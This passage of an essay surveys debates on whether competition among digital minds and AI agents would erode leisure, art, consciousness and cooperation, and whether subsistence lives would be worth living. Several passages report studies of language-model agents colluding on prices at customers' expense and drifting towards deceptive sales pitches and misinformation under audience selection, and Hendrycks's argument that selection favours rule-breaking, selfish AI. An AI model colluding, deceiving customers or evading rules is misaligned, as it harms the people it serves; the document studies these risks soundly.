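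Selection also needs many generations to have much effect. Crossing ten billion light-years would take ten million generations in hops of a thousand light-years, but only ten in hops of a billion. Sandberg thinks long jumps are feasible and would leave much less room for selection than Hanson's model does. They would also make loyalty less of a disadvantage, because a civilization would lose much less by checking its successors ten times than ten million times.

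With few generations and a common speed limit, starting positions matter most. In Sandberg's simplest case, the group with more resources sends faster probes to every place its rival targets and takes everything. The weaker group might aim fewer, faster probes at the best targets, but a stronger group that anticipated this would do the same and still win. A group with good values might therefore need a large lead before the race begins.

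### Holding what has been won

A patient altruist who reaches her galaxies must still keep them. Sandberg assumes that she can, because a civilization able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and an invader would then lose whatever resources it had used in the attack. He makes an exception for invaders with goals beyond acquiring resources, which may well include locusts. The threat of destroying her resources would not deter a locust that wanted to see them burned, so the altruist would need weapons instead. Carlsmith adds that locusts would never agree to limit an arms race.

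Carlsmith is surprised by how many people tell him confidently that war in space would favour the defender. One of them, a commenter on the published transcript of his talk, puts the probability at about 80% and concludes that leaving locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter gives no calculation for the 80%. The 20% is also right only if locusts would take everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is. Even if nobody could take a defended galaxy, locusts could still win many unclaimed ones by reaching them first.

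The same commenter says strong borders would not stop vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state, destroying everything the change reaches. If anyone could trigger it, a reckless group with very few resources could ruin the future for everybody, unless someone policed it everywhere.

Shulman and Christiano's argument is strongest if colonists travel in a few long jumps at a shared top speed and can then defend a galaxy with a small part of its resources. Patient altruists would then keep roughly the share they started with, even against locusts. But if expansion takes millions of short hops, small disadvantages would have time to compound, and if defence uses up most of what it protects, altruists would never be free to use their resources for their goals. There is no experimental evidence on either question yet. How much it takes to keep successors loyal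 is easier to investigate, and it would matter on Earth long before anyone launched a probe.

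## Would competition select against leisure and consciousness?

Competition removes a trait only if minds without it can do the same work more cheaply. Rest, play and consciousness could each survive if the trait adds at least as much to a mind's earnings as it costs, or if designers cannot remove it without damaging something else that earns money. Some of these traits may survive while others do not.

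### Rest and leisure

Emulations would have to sleep, because a simulated brain tires as the original did, and their hardware would still cost money while they slept. Hanson's spurs would avoid most of this expense. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had earlier described a similar scheme, in which the employer regularly saves the emulation's state and starts each short-lived copy from the most productive saved state. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

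Suppose, using made-up numbers, that hardware for one worker costs $1 an hour, or $24 a day. An ordinary emulation rests for 8 hours a day, and fatigue and boredom hold its average output in the other 16 hours to 80% of its peak, so it does the equivalent of 12.8 hours of peak work. Restarted copies run one after another around the clock. Each lasts an hour, spending the first three minutes reading instructions and the rest working at its peak, so together they do 22.8 hours of peak work a day. Competition among their owners would push the price of an hour's peak work down to about $1.05. The ordinary emulation would then earn about $13.50 a day, little more than half of what it costs to run.

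The restarted copies need not feel overworked, because each would remember waking from a good night's sleep, and perhaps a holiday before that. But very little rest would take place, since a million copies could share the memory of one night's sleep.

The saving from restarting depends on how much a copy needs to know. In the example, restarting no longer saves anything once a copy spends more than 28 minutes of its hour reading up on the job. A doctor following a difficult case or a mathematician halfway through a proof could easily need longer. Shulman proposes saving a new snapshot after the worker has learned what the job requires, then copying it for each part of the job. This works well if the parts are independent, but if each step depends on the results of the last, some worker has to keep running to remember them, and that worker will get tired.

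Like spurs, these copies lose the experience they gain. If experience made a worker 10% more productive every month, an ordinary emulation would overtake copies of its younger self after about six months. But the employer could save a new snapshot of the experienced worker each month, so the copies would never be more than a month behind. The economy would still need some workers with continuous lives, who studied, rested and gained experience, to supply the snapshots.

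Employers could also run trials on copies to find better ways of teaching them. Shulman thinks such gains could matter more than the saving on sleep, because they accumulate.

All of this is easier if the workers accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A copy deleted after an hour faces a harder case, because its replacement will remember nothing of that hour. But as with copying for low pay, a few willing workers would be enough.

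### Play, art and display

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom considers whether dancing, jokes and poetry might survive as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a splendid tail, so a peahen that prefers such a tail gets a healthy mate. A digital mind might compose music to show that it had ability and resources to spare. If the music won it partners and allies, these gains would make up for the resources it had used.

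Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. Many of nature's displays serve to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves do not need mates. Easier ways to prove one's qualities may also become available. Professional lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Finally, costly signals might survive but have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs had great quantities of wealth destroyed in public.

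The argument about mates covers only some displays, because people also try to impress rivals and allies. Audits are a more serious threat to art, and copying makes them even easier. An auditor who has examined one template has in effect examined its million copies. A single concert by the template would also demonstrate the ability of every copy, so most minds would never have to perform even if display remained useful. Audits work less well for qualities that nobody knows how to measure. For example, the only way to prove that a mind can write a good joke may be to have it write one.

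Play might also be useful in itself. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes play and curiosity as drives that make a learner leave its comfort zone and explore. Any mind that learns by trial and error needs to explore, so he expects such drives to be useful under competition.

An older experiment suggests that competition can produce exploration without curiosity. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) trained simple agents by rewarding successful behaviour. The agents lived on simulated islands, and a group's numbers grew on the islands where its members earned the most reward. In one game, the agents were young clams that could swim until they chose to settle, and then could never move again. Clams that settled immediately got a modest, steady supply of food, but much richer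 feeding places lay out of sight, more than ten steps away.

Agents that trained alone settled at once and never found the places rich in food. Leibo and colleagues then gave solitary agents an artificial form of curiosity by rewarding them for observations they had failed to predict. These agents found the rich places occasionally but not reliably. Agents trained on crowded islands had a different reason to explore. The agents were simulated clams that got nothing to eat if their shells touched, so they had to swim away from one another, and some reached the rich places. They kept going there when the researchers tested them alone. Crowding had made them explore without their having to enjoy it. One simple game cannot show whether more capable minds would need curiosity, but it does show that agents that need to explore will not necessarily come to enjoy exploring.

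### Traits that nobody pays for

A trait can also disappear when nobody is selecting against it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

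In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. Their average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and by the end their instructions contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Mistakes earned no reward, but the model gets sums right by writing out the steps, so agents that saved tokens also lost accuracy.

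The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed two agents at random each round. In that version, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant with ten runs, so random rewriting does not explain the collapse.

The experiment covered only a few generations of selection. A run in the token market replaced about 50 agents, enough to turn over a population of 20 two or three times. Selection worked that quickly because the differences in profit were large, whereas a trait with a 1% advantage would need hundreds of generations to take over. The language model itself never changed. Real customers would eventually stop paying for wrong answers, but they might not notice the loss of something they could not check.

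### Consciousness

Few employers would pay extra for a conscious worker unless consciousness affected the work. Selection would therefore act on consciousness mainly through its connection with things that have a price, and theories of consciousness disagree about that connection.

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, a mind contains many specialized processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to all of them at once. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road can recall that children follow balls, and brake, because what she sees reaches both her memory and the processes that control her feet. If the theory is right and capable minds need this kind of central system, employers who want workers that can handle surprises will use conscious ones, whether or not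 they care about consciousness.

This protection would not extend to every job. A module that only does arithmetic needs no workspace, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario has many such modules. But modules that work together must exchange information, and if a colony of them did so through a shared workspace, the theory would suggest that the colony itself was conscious. Bostrom's comparison of such colonies with companies would then be misleading. But another way of coordinating the modules might work better than a shared workspace. Bostrom points out that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons, and that software could exchange far more information between its parts.

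Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole in ways that separate parts could not, whatever program it runs. Supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even while simulating a human brain in full detail. If they are right, competition between emulations would have almost no consciousness to remove, because nearly all of it would already have been lost in the move from brains to standard chips. Consciousness might return if engineers adopted chips wired more like brains to save energy, then disappear again when a later design changed the wiring.

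Some philosophers think that consciousness has no effects. The biologist Thomas Huxley compared it in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without contributing to it. If they are right, selection could not favour consciousness directly, but it could change the processes that produce it. Consciousness would last only as long as the most efficient minds happened to produce it, and a more efficient design might do the same work without it.

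If consciousness depends on the hardware or has no effects, nobody could detect its loss by watching how the workers behave. An accurate emulation would say it was conscious because the original person would have said so, and later versions might say whatever their customers preferred to hear. If consciousness is a function, an inspector could look for the mechanism that performs it, but the inspection would be only as reliable as the theory behind it.

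The fact that evolution produced conscious animals does not show whether competition among digital minds would preserve consciousness. Consciousness may have been useful, or it may have been a by-product of something else that was. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, but the colour does not help carry the oxygen. Someone designing artificial blood could keep the ability to carry oxygen and drop the colour. No experiment has yet shown whether consciousness could be dropped in the same way.

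Consciousness could also survive because somebody wants it to. Carlsmith counts it among the good values that would have to compete in a world where AI did all the work. Owners who cared about it could pay for conscious minds as people now pay for gardens. Its survival would then depend on how much wealth those owners kept, regardless of whether the most efficient workers were conscious.

### Cooperation

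Friendship and fairness may have a better chance of surviving than art, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone. Millidge argues that human values came from Malthusian competition. Affection helps animals form alliances, and anger makes them punish cheats. Societies then turned such drives into ideas like honour, duty and justice, which they could teach to the next generation. He also disputes Alexander's view that spare resources allow good things to flourish. He thinks creatures released from competition mostly drift, losing abilities without gaining anything they value.

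Whether honesty is a mind's best policy depends on how many more deals it expects to make. Suppose two minds trade repeatedly. Each gets 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a cheat gets 5 from an honest partner. If nobody trusts a cheat again, cheating gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later deal, so honesty is better if the two expect more than one further deal. A copy that its employer will delete within the hour has no later deals, so its good behaviour would have to come from concern for its copy clan's reputation.

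Millidge lists other conditions that cooperation needs, including roughly equal power and good communication, and is unsure whether AI systems would meet them. One of his doubts concerns rules such as "do not steal", which he thinks people follow partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. A mind with enough computing power could calculate each case and might conclude that it should almost never steal. It would then behave well without having anything a philosopher would call a value, and might steal on the rare occasions when the calculation favored it.

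Leibo and colleagues studied cooperation in another game, with 960 agents spread over 60 islands. The agents ate two kinds of shrub, each of which slowed the growth of the other. An agent earned more by eating only one kind, which also helped the agents that ate the other. When the agents belonged to four species that learned separately, competition led them to specialize in ways that benefited one another, and they earned more per head than a single species did. But the experiment was only partly Malthusian, because the total population was fixed and a group could grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. The species also improved through training, with no inherited variation for selection to act on.

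In experiments with language models, the effect of selection depends on which model the researchers use. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents repeatedly chose whether to donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5.

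Cooperation among competitors can also harm everyone else, so its survival would not necessarily mean that friendship had survived. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model write and improve strategic advice for agents that set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to collude at customers' expense without any explicit agreement, and their strategies also worked in new markets.

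Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. AI development could meet the conditions for selection, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Like Carlsmith, he thinks moral rules can be a handicap. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so companies will tend to copy the second. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might cooperate, but he doubts that this would protect humans, who would have little to offer in return once machines could do everything better.

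The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich find this unconvincing as it stands. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so when intelligent beings direct it. Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals to breed, and people could likewise choose obedient AI systems. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of making selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in living things, so the disagreement is about who does the selecting.

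### Winning customers and votes

Domestication works only on traits that the breeder can see. A customer choosing between two sales pitches may reward a false claim while believing she is rewarding the better product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models when an audience chooses between their messages. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about the news. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the preferred versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

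Training usually made the messages more popular, and in nine of ten comparisons it also made one kind of harmful content more common. With the second method, Llama won about 56% of its sales contests against the untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing became a report of 80. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

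These results fit Hendrycks's argument only in part. Training reduced false information in Llama's social media posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. A model can evidently develop bad habits through competition even when those habits do little to help it win, just as the agents in the token market became less accurate although nobody rewarded errors.

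El and Zou trained each model once on the audience's choices, and no model had descendants or went out of business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) distinguishes the effect of such training from the possibly weaker effect of merely operating among competitors. Over many generations, small increases in dishonesty might accumulate, or customers might learn to check claims and stop buying from sellers who had deceived them. The latter would depend on whether customers discovered the deception and could recognize the seller's copies.

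## Would lives at subsistence be worth living?

Even if competition leaves digital minds conscious, sociable and able to rest, their lives could still be miserable. They could also be content on very little pay.

### Hanson's defence of poor lives

Hanson defends the em economy partly by pointing to the past. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says that almost all animals that ever lived, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion people when he was writing lived near subsistence. Many of those people valued their lives, and anyone who thinks that poverty alone makes a life worthless has to conclude that they were mistaken.

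Ems would also escape much of what made past poverty hard, including hunger, illness, pain and sudden death. Hanson expects most of their jobs to be at least modestly challenging, their entertainment to be excellent, and their retirement to be comfortable. Since nearly every em would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it does in a rich society. In the passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he adds that the new era might contain far more creatures "who consider their lives worth living" than the present one.

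Caplan thinks the appeal to history backfires. If a middle-class American couple learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage, it would not comfort them to hear that almost every animal had shared this fate. In a second exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that a fact can be worth remembering even if it isn't reassuring, and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the em era. Caplan replied that Hanson often presents the era favourably, then, when somebody objects, claims he is only describing it.

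Caplan is right that a condition can be both usual and bad. For most of history, it was common for parents to lose a child. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people living in poverty do not romanticize life on very little, as some others do. But these people often face hunger and illness that ems would avoid, and people can be dissatisfied with their lives and still be glad to have them. History therefore shows that a poor life can be worth living, but Hanson needs to show that an em's life would be.

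Caplan's other objection is that whoever runs an em's hardware controls its comforts, and might inflict hunger and pain to make it work harder. Hanson doubted that pain motivates skilled workers, and noted that slaves in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were not known for high output. Caplan answered that those labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. If so, their low output is weak evidence about what an owner who cared only about production could achieve by terror.

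In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander concedes more to Hanson than Caplan does. He finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy working 18 hours a day because employers copied only people who feel that way. He still objects, because he values more than happiness and security. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a society with plenty of food, full employment and little crime, yet readers take it as a warning. Alexander admits that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he does not think he has to give them up for that reason. He is also suspicious of people who approve of all future values in advance, because they usually imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own.

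Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander seems to find no value in people except during their leisure. Hanson finds it odd to deny that an em could have a valuable life when most of the people society admires are workaholics who are equally devoted to their work. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks hard work by itself ruins a life. But admired workaholics have other wishes and choose to put work first, so the reply doesn't cover the case that worries Alexander most, in which an employer controls the worker's reward centre and the worker cannot want anything except its task.

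### Would the work be enjoyable?

How ems would feel matters on almost any theory of value. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers what might determine their feelings. He warns readers against imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because the worker might have a very different mind.

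Evidence about living people is mildly encouraging. In worldwide surveys, most people call themselves quite happy or very happy, and the average answer is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had good and bad feelings, the balance is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are somewhat happier, but the effect of income is modest.

Bostrom thinks it would be hazardous to apply these figures to emulations, because somebody could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Without regulation, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood produced the most work. One might argue that moderate happiness has helped people succeed in most times and places, so it would probably help emulations too. Bostrom replies that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna might not suit edited minds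 in virtual offices.

Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread among early humans because it showed others that a person was healthy, well liked and confident about the future. People would then be happier than their work alone requires, and an employer of digital minds who had no use for the signal could remove the excess happiness. Joyful workers might also be more inclined to make creative leaps that most employers don't want, while anxious ones might concentrate on avoiding mistakes. As an extreme case, Bostrom describes a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, which will also be its death, is 49 years away.

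Bostrom treats the good outcome as equally possible. Virtual surroundings are cheap, so emulations could work in mountaintop palaces or on beaches, in comfortable clothes and with no insects. More importantly, if people do most jobs best in a state of "joyful eagerness", an economy of emulations could be close to paradise. He doesn't say which mood is more likely to prevail, and recommends making sure that somebody could intervene if things went badly.

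Choosing willing workers does not ensure that the workers are happy. People who love their work are the most likely to volunteer for more of it, but employers select for output. Suppose a cheerful worker completes 100 tasks a day and an anxious one completes 101 at the same running cost. Competition favours the anxious worker, and customers never learn how either of them felt.

Consent offers some protection. If every mind were as choosy about copying as Hanson's lawyer, the population would consist of lives that looked acceptable beforehand. But a commenter in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that some egoists don't identify with their copies, and would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to them. The commenter added that once wages had fallen, people facing starvation would accept experiments on their own minds on similar terms. Selection for minds that value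 life even when it is hard also weakens the protection, because such a mind could sincerely endorse a life in which it felt bad most of the time. Whether that life counts as good depends on whether one judges lives by how they feel or by whether their owners want them.

### Adding up the lives

People who agree on how well each mind's life goes could still disagree about whether a crowded world is better than a sparse one. *Population Ethics*, a survey of the field, describes several approaches, including the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, and the average view, which ranks them by well-being per individual.

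Suppose we measure welfare on a scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. A policy that limits copying leads to 4 minds, each with welfare 10. Free copying leads to 100 minds, each with a welfare that might be 1, 0 or −1.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minds at 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 minds at 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 minds at 0 | 0 | 0 |
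| 100 minds at −1 | −100 | −1 |

If each of the 100 minds has a life barely worth living, free copying is better on the total view and the limit is better on the average view. On the total view, enough lives at 0.01 would be better than the four excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

If the workers are unconscious, their welfare is zero and the four minds are better on both the total and average views. One could also say that unconscious workers have no lives to average, so the last column should be blank. If each worker's welfare is −1, the four minds are again better on both views, but the number of workers matters only on the total view, where a million minds at −1 are 10,000 times as bad as a hundred.

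Under two compromise views, the ranking depends on a further choice. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each life's welfare before adding up the results, so adding a barely good life doesn't improve the world. In the example, the four minds rank higher if the threshold is above 0.625. With a threshold of 2, the 100 lives at welfare 1 count as −100, although each is good for the mind that lives it. A variable-value view behaves like the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. One version multiplies average welfare by a measure of population size in which each life adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. At 1%, the 100 minds score about 63 and the four score about 39. At 10%, the 100 score about 10 and the four about 34.

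The two groups could also coexist, since Hanson expects humans to live on as rich investors alongside the ems. Suppose the four minds keep their welfare of 10 and the 100 minds at 1 join them. The total rises to 140, while the average falls from 10 to about 1.35. On the average view, this change is a large loss, even though nobody is worse off and every new life is worth living. This is awkward for anyone who uses averages to condemn the em economy.

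Part of the dispute is about whether it matters that possible minds never exist. In the reading group, a commenter objected that universal abundance requires strict limits on population, and so means abundance for those already alive and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". Many people would answer that someone who never exists cannot be poor. Ord (2014) is closer to the commenter's position, arguing in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that people discussing population often count the downsides of growth but ignore the intrinsic benefits of having more people.

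Uncertainty about mood matters most to those who accept the total view. If the 100 minds will all be at either 1 or −1, their expected total exceeds 40 only if the chance of the good outcome is above 70%. With a million minds, a chance just over 50% would be enough, but the bad outcome would total −1,000,000 instead of −100. People who hold the total view therefore have the strongest reason to welcome a vast em population, but also the most to lose if Bostrom's treadmill turns out to be accurate.

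### Life among the locusts

The em economy at least begins with people. A world of Carlsmith's locust-like agents is a harsher case, and many futurists assume it would contain nothing of value. Carlsmith thinks they may be underestimating it, and regretted calling the agents locusts because that name is prejudicial.

Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems before their rivals did, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. One member of Carlsmith's audience doubted this, suggesting that a superintelligence could release a mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith answered that a blight would eventually meet competitors who could think. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, the locusts would be conscious. They might also feel pleasure when they got what they wanted, and cooperate because it benefited them. Unlike a uniform universe of paperclips,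 their world could be varied, with strategies constantly changing as they do in an ecosystem.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on any of this. When two things merely tend to go together, strong selection for one usually separates them. He answers the claim that a gazelle is beautiful because evolution made it fast by pointing out that missiles and factories are also designed for a purpose, and he finds those less beautiful. Locusts that cooperated with useful partners would have no reason to be kind to the weak. When another audience member suggested that the locusts might develop good things nobody has thought of yet, Carlsmith replied that it is hard to see why unplanned competition would happen to produce them.

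Carlsmith was also asked whether competition might reward goodness, as markets reward firms that give customers what they want. He answered that markets serve those who can pay. An unconscious agent that wants staples and another that wants paperclips could trade and build factories very efficiently. Their economy would be good if satisfying any agent's preferences is good, but it would have no value if only conscious beings matter.

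Carlsmith compares a locust world with nature. The comparison shows how hard the question is, because people disagree about whether nature contains more good than bad even though they can observe it. He concludes that unrestrained competition is likely enough to be very bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

### Value erosion

A world can also be disappointing without being bad. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) calls the gradual loss of things people value because they reduce competitive performance "value erosion". Alexander's essay on Moloch describes the same mechanism, but Dafoe reaches it by generalizing from safety, where developers racing to build a system may skip precautions that slow them down. He gives Hanson's em economy as an example because he thinks it would lose most values that don't suit market competition, though he notes that Hanson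 tends not to emphasize this.

Dafoe (2022) names privacy, relative equality and competitive markets as values under competitive pressure today. For example, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A country that accepted this argument would tolerate a more concentrated market than it wanted in order to keep up with a rival.

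People often object that centuries of technological and military competition have left humans freer and better off. Dafoe replies that the first farmers did not obviously gain from farming. People did gain after the industrial revolution, but perhaps only because machines made their labour more productive and states needed educated, cooperative citizens. AI could reverse both conditions by replacing workers and reducing governments' need for public support. If Dafoe is right about the cause, the gains of the past two centuries are weak evidence that workers would live well in an economy where they can be copied.

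How much erosion would be a catastrophe depends on what else was possible. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Assadi points out that a future can meet this definition and still be good overall. The best possible futures might be many times better than good ones, because the number of lives and their quality could vary enormously. He grants that competition has produced many good things, but sees no reason to expect it to favor what is good so reliably that little would be lost.

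Suppose the best achievable future is worth 10,000, extinction is worth zero, and competition leads to a future worth 100. Its inhabitants are glad to be alive, but 99% of the possible value is gone, which by this measure is nearly as great a loss as extinction. A future worth −100 would be worse than extinction.

The size of the shortfall also affects how much priority to give to preventing extinction. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is sure humanity's survival would be good has to ask how good before setting that priority. In the example, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 100 if survivors would reach the best future, but only 1 if they would end up in the competitive one.

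These figures are based on a permanent loss. If a bleak em era lasted two years and left its successors free to build something better, it could be terrible for trillions of minds and still reduce the value of the long-run future very little.

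## Would the equilibrium be permanent?

A competitive economy of digital minds could outlast any empire because nobody has to work to maintain it. A dictator needs police, loyal successors and a way to put down revolts, whereas in a Malthusian equilibrium, anyone who departs from the usual practice ends up with a smaller share of the wealth or the population. An owner who pays her workers more than their running costs has less to invest than her rivals, and a group that limits its own copying becomes a smaller part of the population every year.

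A country could try to protect its citizens by taxing drudgery and subsidizing leisure. Bostrom argues that selection would then operate among countries instead, favouring those that put all their effort into growth. An alliance of countries would face the same selection if it had rivals outside it.

The equilibrium would also recover from some disasters. If one destroyed half the minds but left the factories intact, the survivors' work would become scarce and well paid, copying would be profitable again, and one doubling would restore the population. But the equilibrium may not survive a large enough disturbance.

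### Why growth cannot outrun copying for ever

One hope is that wealth could keep growing faster than the population. Bostrom's point about settlers who spread through space at the speed of light shows why this cannot last, and it is easy to put numbers on it. After *t* years, the settlers have reached everything within *t* light-years, a sphere whose volume V grows as the cube of time. Each year it grows by the fraction

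(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

which is 3% after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000.

Suppose the number of minds grows by only 1% a year. Space per mind increases for 300 years, until the growth rate of available space, 3/t, has fallen to 1%, and then shrinks. By year 1,000 it is about 3% of its peak, and by year 2,000 about 0.001%.

Better technology could get more out of each star, though probably not without limit. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi presents an argument he associates with the engineer Eric Drexler. The laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task, such as growing food or performing a calculation, probably have a best method, and progress slows as people approach it. If the best methods were a million times better than those in use when copying began, the improvement would support only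 about 20 doublings of the population.

These limits cap total wealth, but they don't show that the population will grow until everyone is poor. Assadi bases that claim partly on how easily digital minds can be copied, which would let the population grow without broad agreement. He is less sure that groups such as the Amish will eventually outnumber everyone else, and recommends a paper that disputes this, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Such growth can fail if too many children leave. For example, a group with enough children to double every generation would shrink by 20% each generation if 60% of them left and had smaller families, as outsiders do. Digital minds would be less likely to leave, because a copy starts with all of the original's wishes.

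### Fixed practices and changed wishes

Assadi's argument from technological stagnation gives a reason why an economy with no room left to grow might also stop changing its practices. Today technology changes so fast that few practices keep their advantage long enough to spread everywhere. If technology settled down, the most competitive practices would have enough time to take over, and no new invention would displace them.

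However, this assumes that one set of practices beats all the others. Competition can also cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Trusting traders might do better than suspicious ones because they waste less on checking. Cheats might then exploit the trusting traders, and suspicious traders might drive out the cheats. Practices would keep changing even though technology did not, while pay could stay at subsistence throughout.

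Assadi's other route to permanence is that competition changes what minds want. After 10,000 years of employers copying minds that love work and dislike leisure, perhaps nobody would want to end the competition, even if somebody discovered a cheap way to do it. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says it is a reasonable bet that the minds living in such a future will approve of it. He therefore asks whether people would have chosen that future beforehand rather than whether its inhabitants are satisfied.

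Digital copying could make values last much longer than human values do. Assadi draws on a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence and lock-in. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written records preserve only some of what their writers meant, and people can lose or destroy them. AI systems need not age or die, and error correction could preserve a detailed account of their goals indefinitely. If a system's goals drifted, its operators might be able to restore an earlier version. Such systems could also make decisions and enforce laws, so institutions could last as long as the values behind them.

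Assadi presents this as a way for humanity to choose its future. It suits a single power better than a world of competitors, because somebody must decide to restore the earlier version, and in a competitive economy the drifted version may be earning more. An owner who restores the old version will then lose business to one who keeps the new version, so copying can preserve a competitor's values without preserving its market share.

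Exact copying could also undermine Assadi's second route to permanence. If minds can keep their goals unchanged, competition can change the population's goals only by replacing some minds with others. A patient altruist who competed as hard as everyone else could keep its goal of ending the competition for millions of years. The case for lock-in therefore supports a permanent competitive equilibrium only if the winners have already stopped changing and none of them secretly wants to end the competition.

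### The farming economy as a test

Humanity has already left one Malthusian equilibrium. It lasted from the first farms, more than 10,000 years ago, until about 1800.

In a Malthusian economy, better farming should put more people on the land without making them richer. There is some evidence that this happened in Britain and China. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki, 2022) cites estimates that Britain's population grew by an average of 0.43% a year between 1500 and 1700, and China's by 0.27% between 1480 and 1740. Both populations at least doubled, but output per person was similar in the two countries until about 1750. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz concluded that even near 1820, farm workers in China's Yangzi Delta produced within 10% of what English farm workers did, although each acre there produced several times as much.

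Aoki follows the economic historian Gregory Clark in assuming that income per person was roughly constant before industrialization, whereas Angus Maddison's figures show that world income per person was already growing. If Maddison is right, output was growing slightly faster than population, and the Malthusian equilibrium was weakening long before it ended.

Economists also disagree about whether the Malthusian economy had to end. In a model that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, a larger population improves technology faster. Population and technological progress both increase gradually, and when the population reaches a certain size, the economy switches to modern growth without any outside cause.

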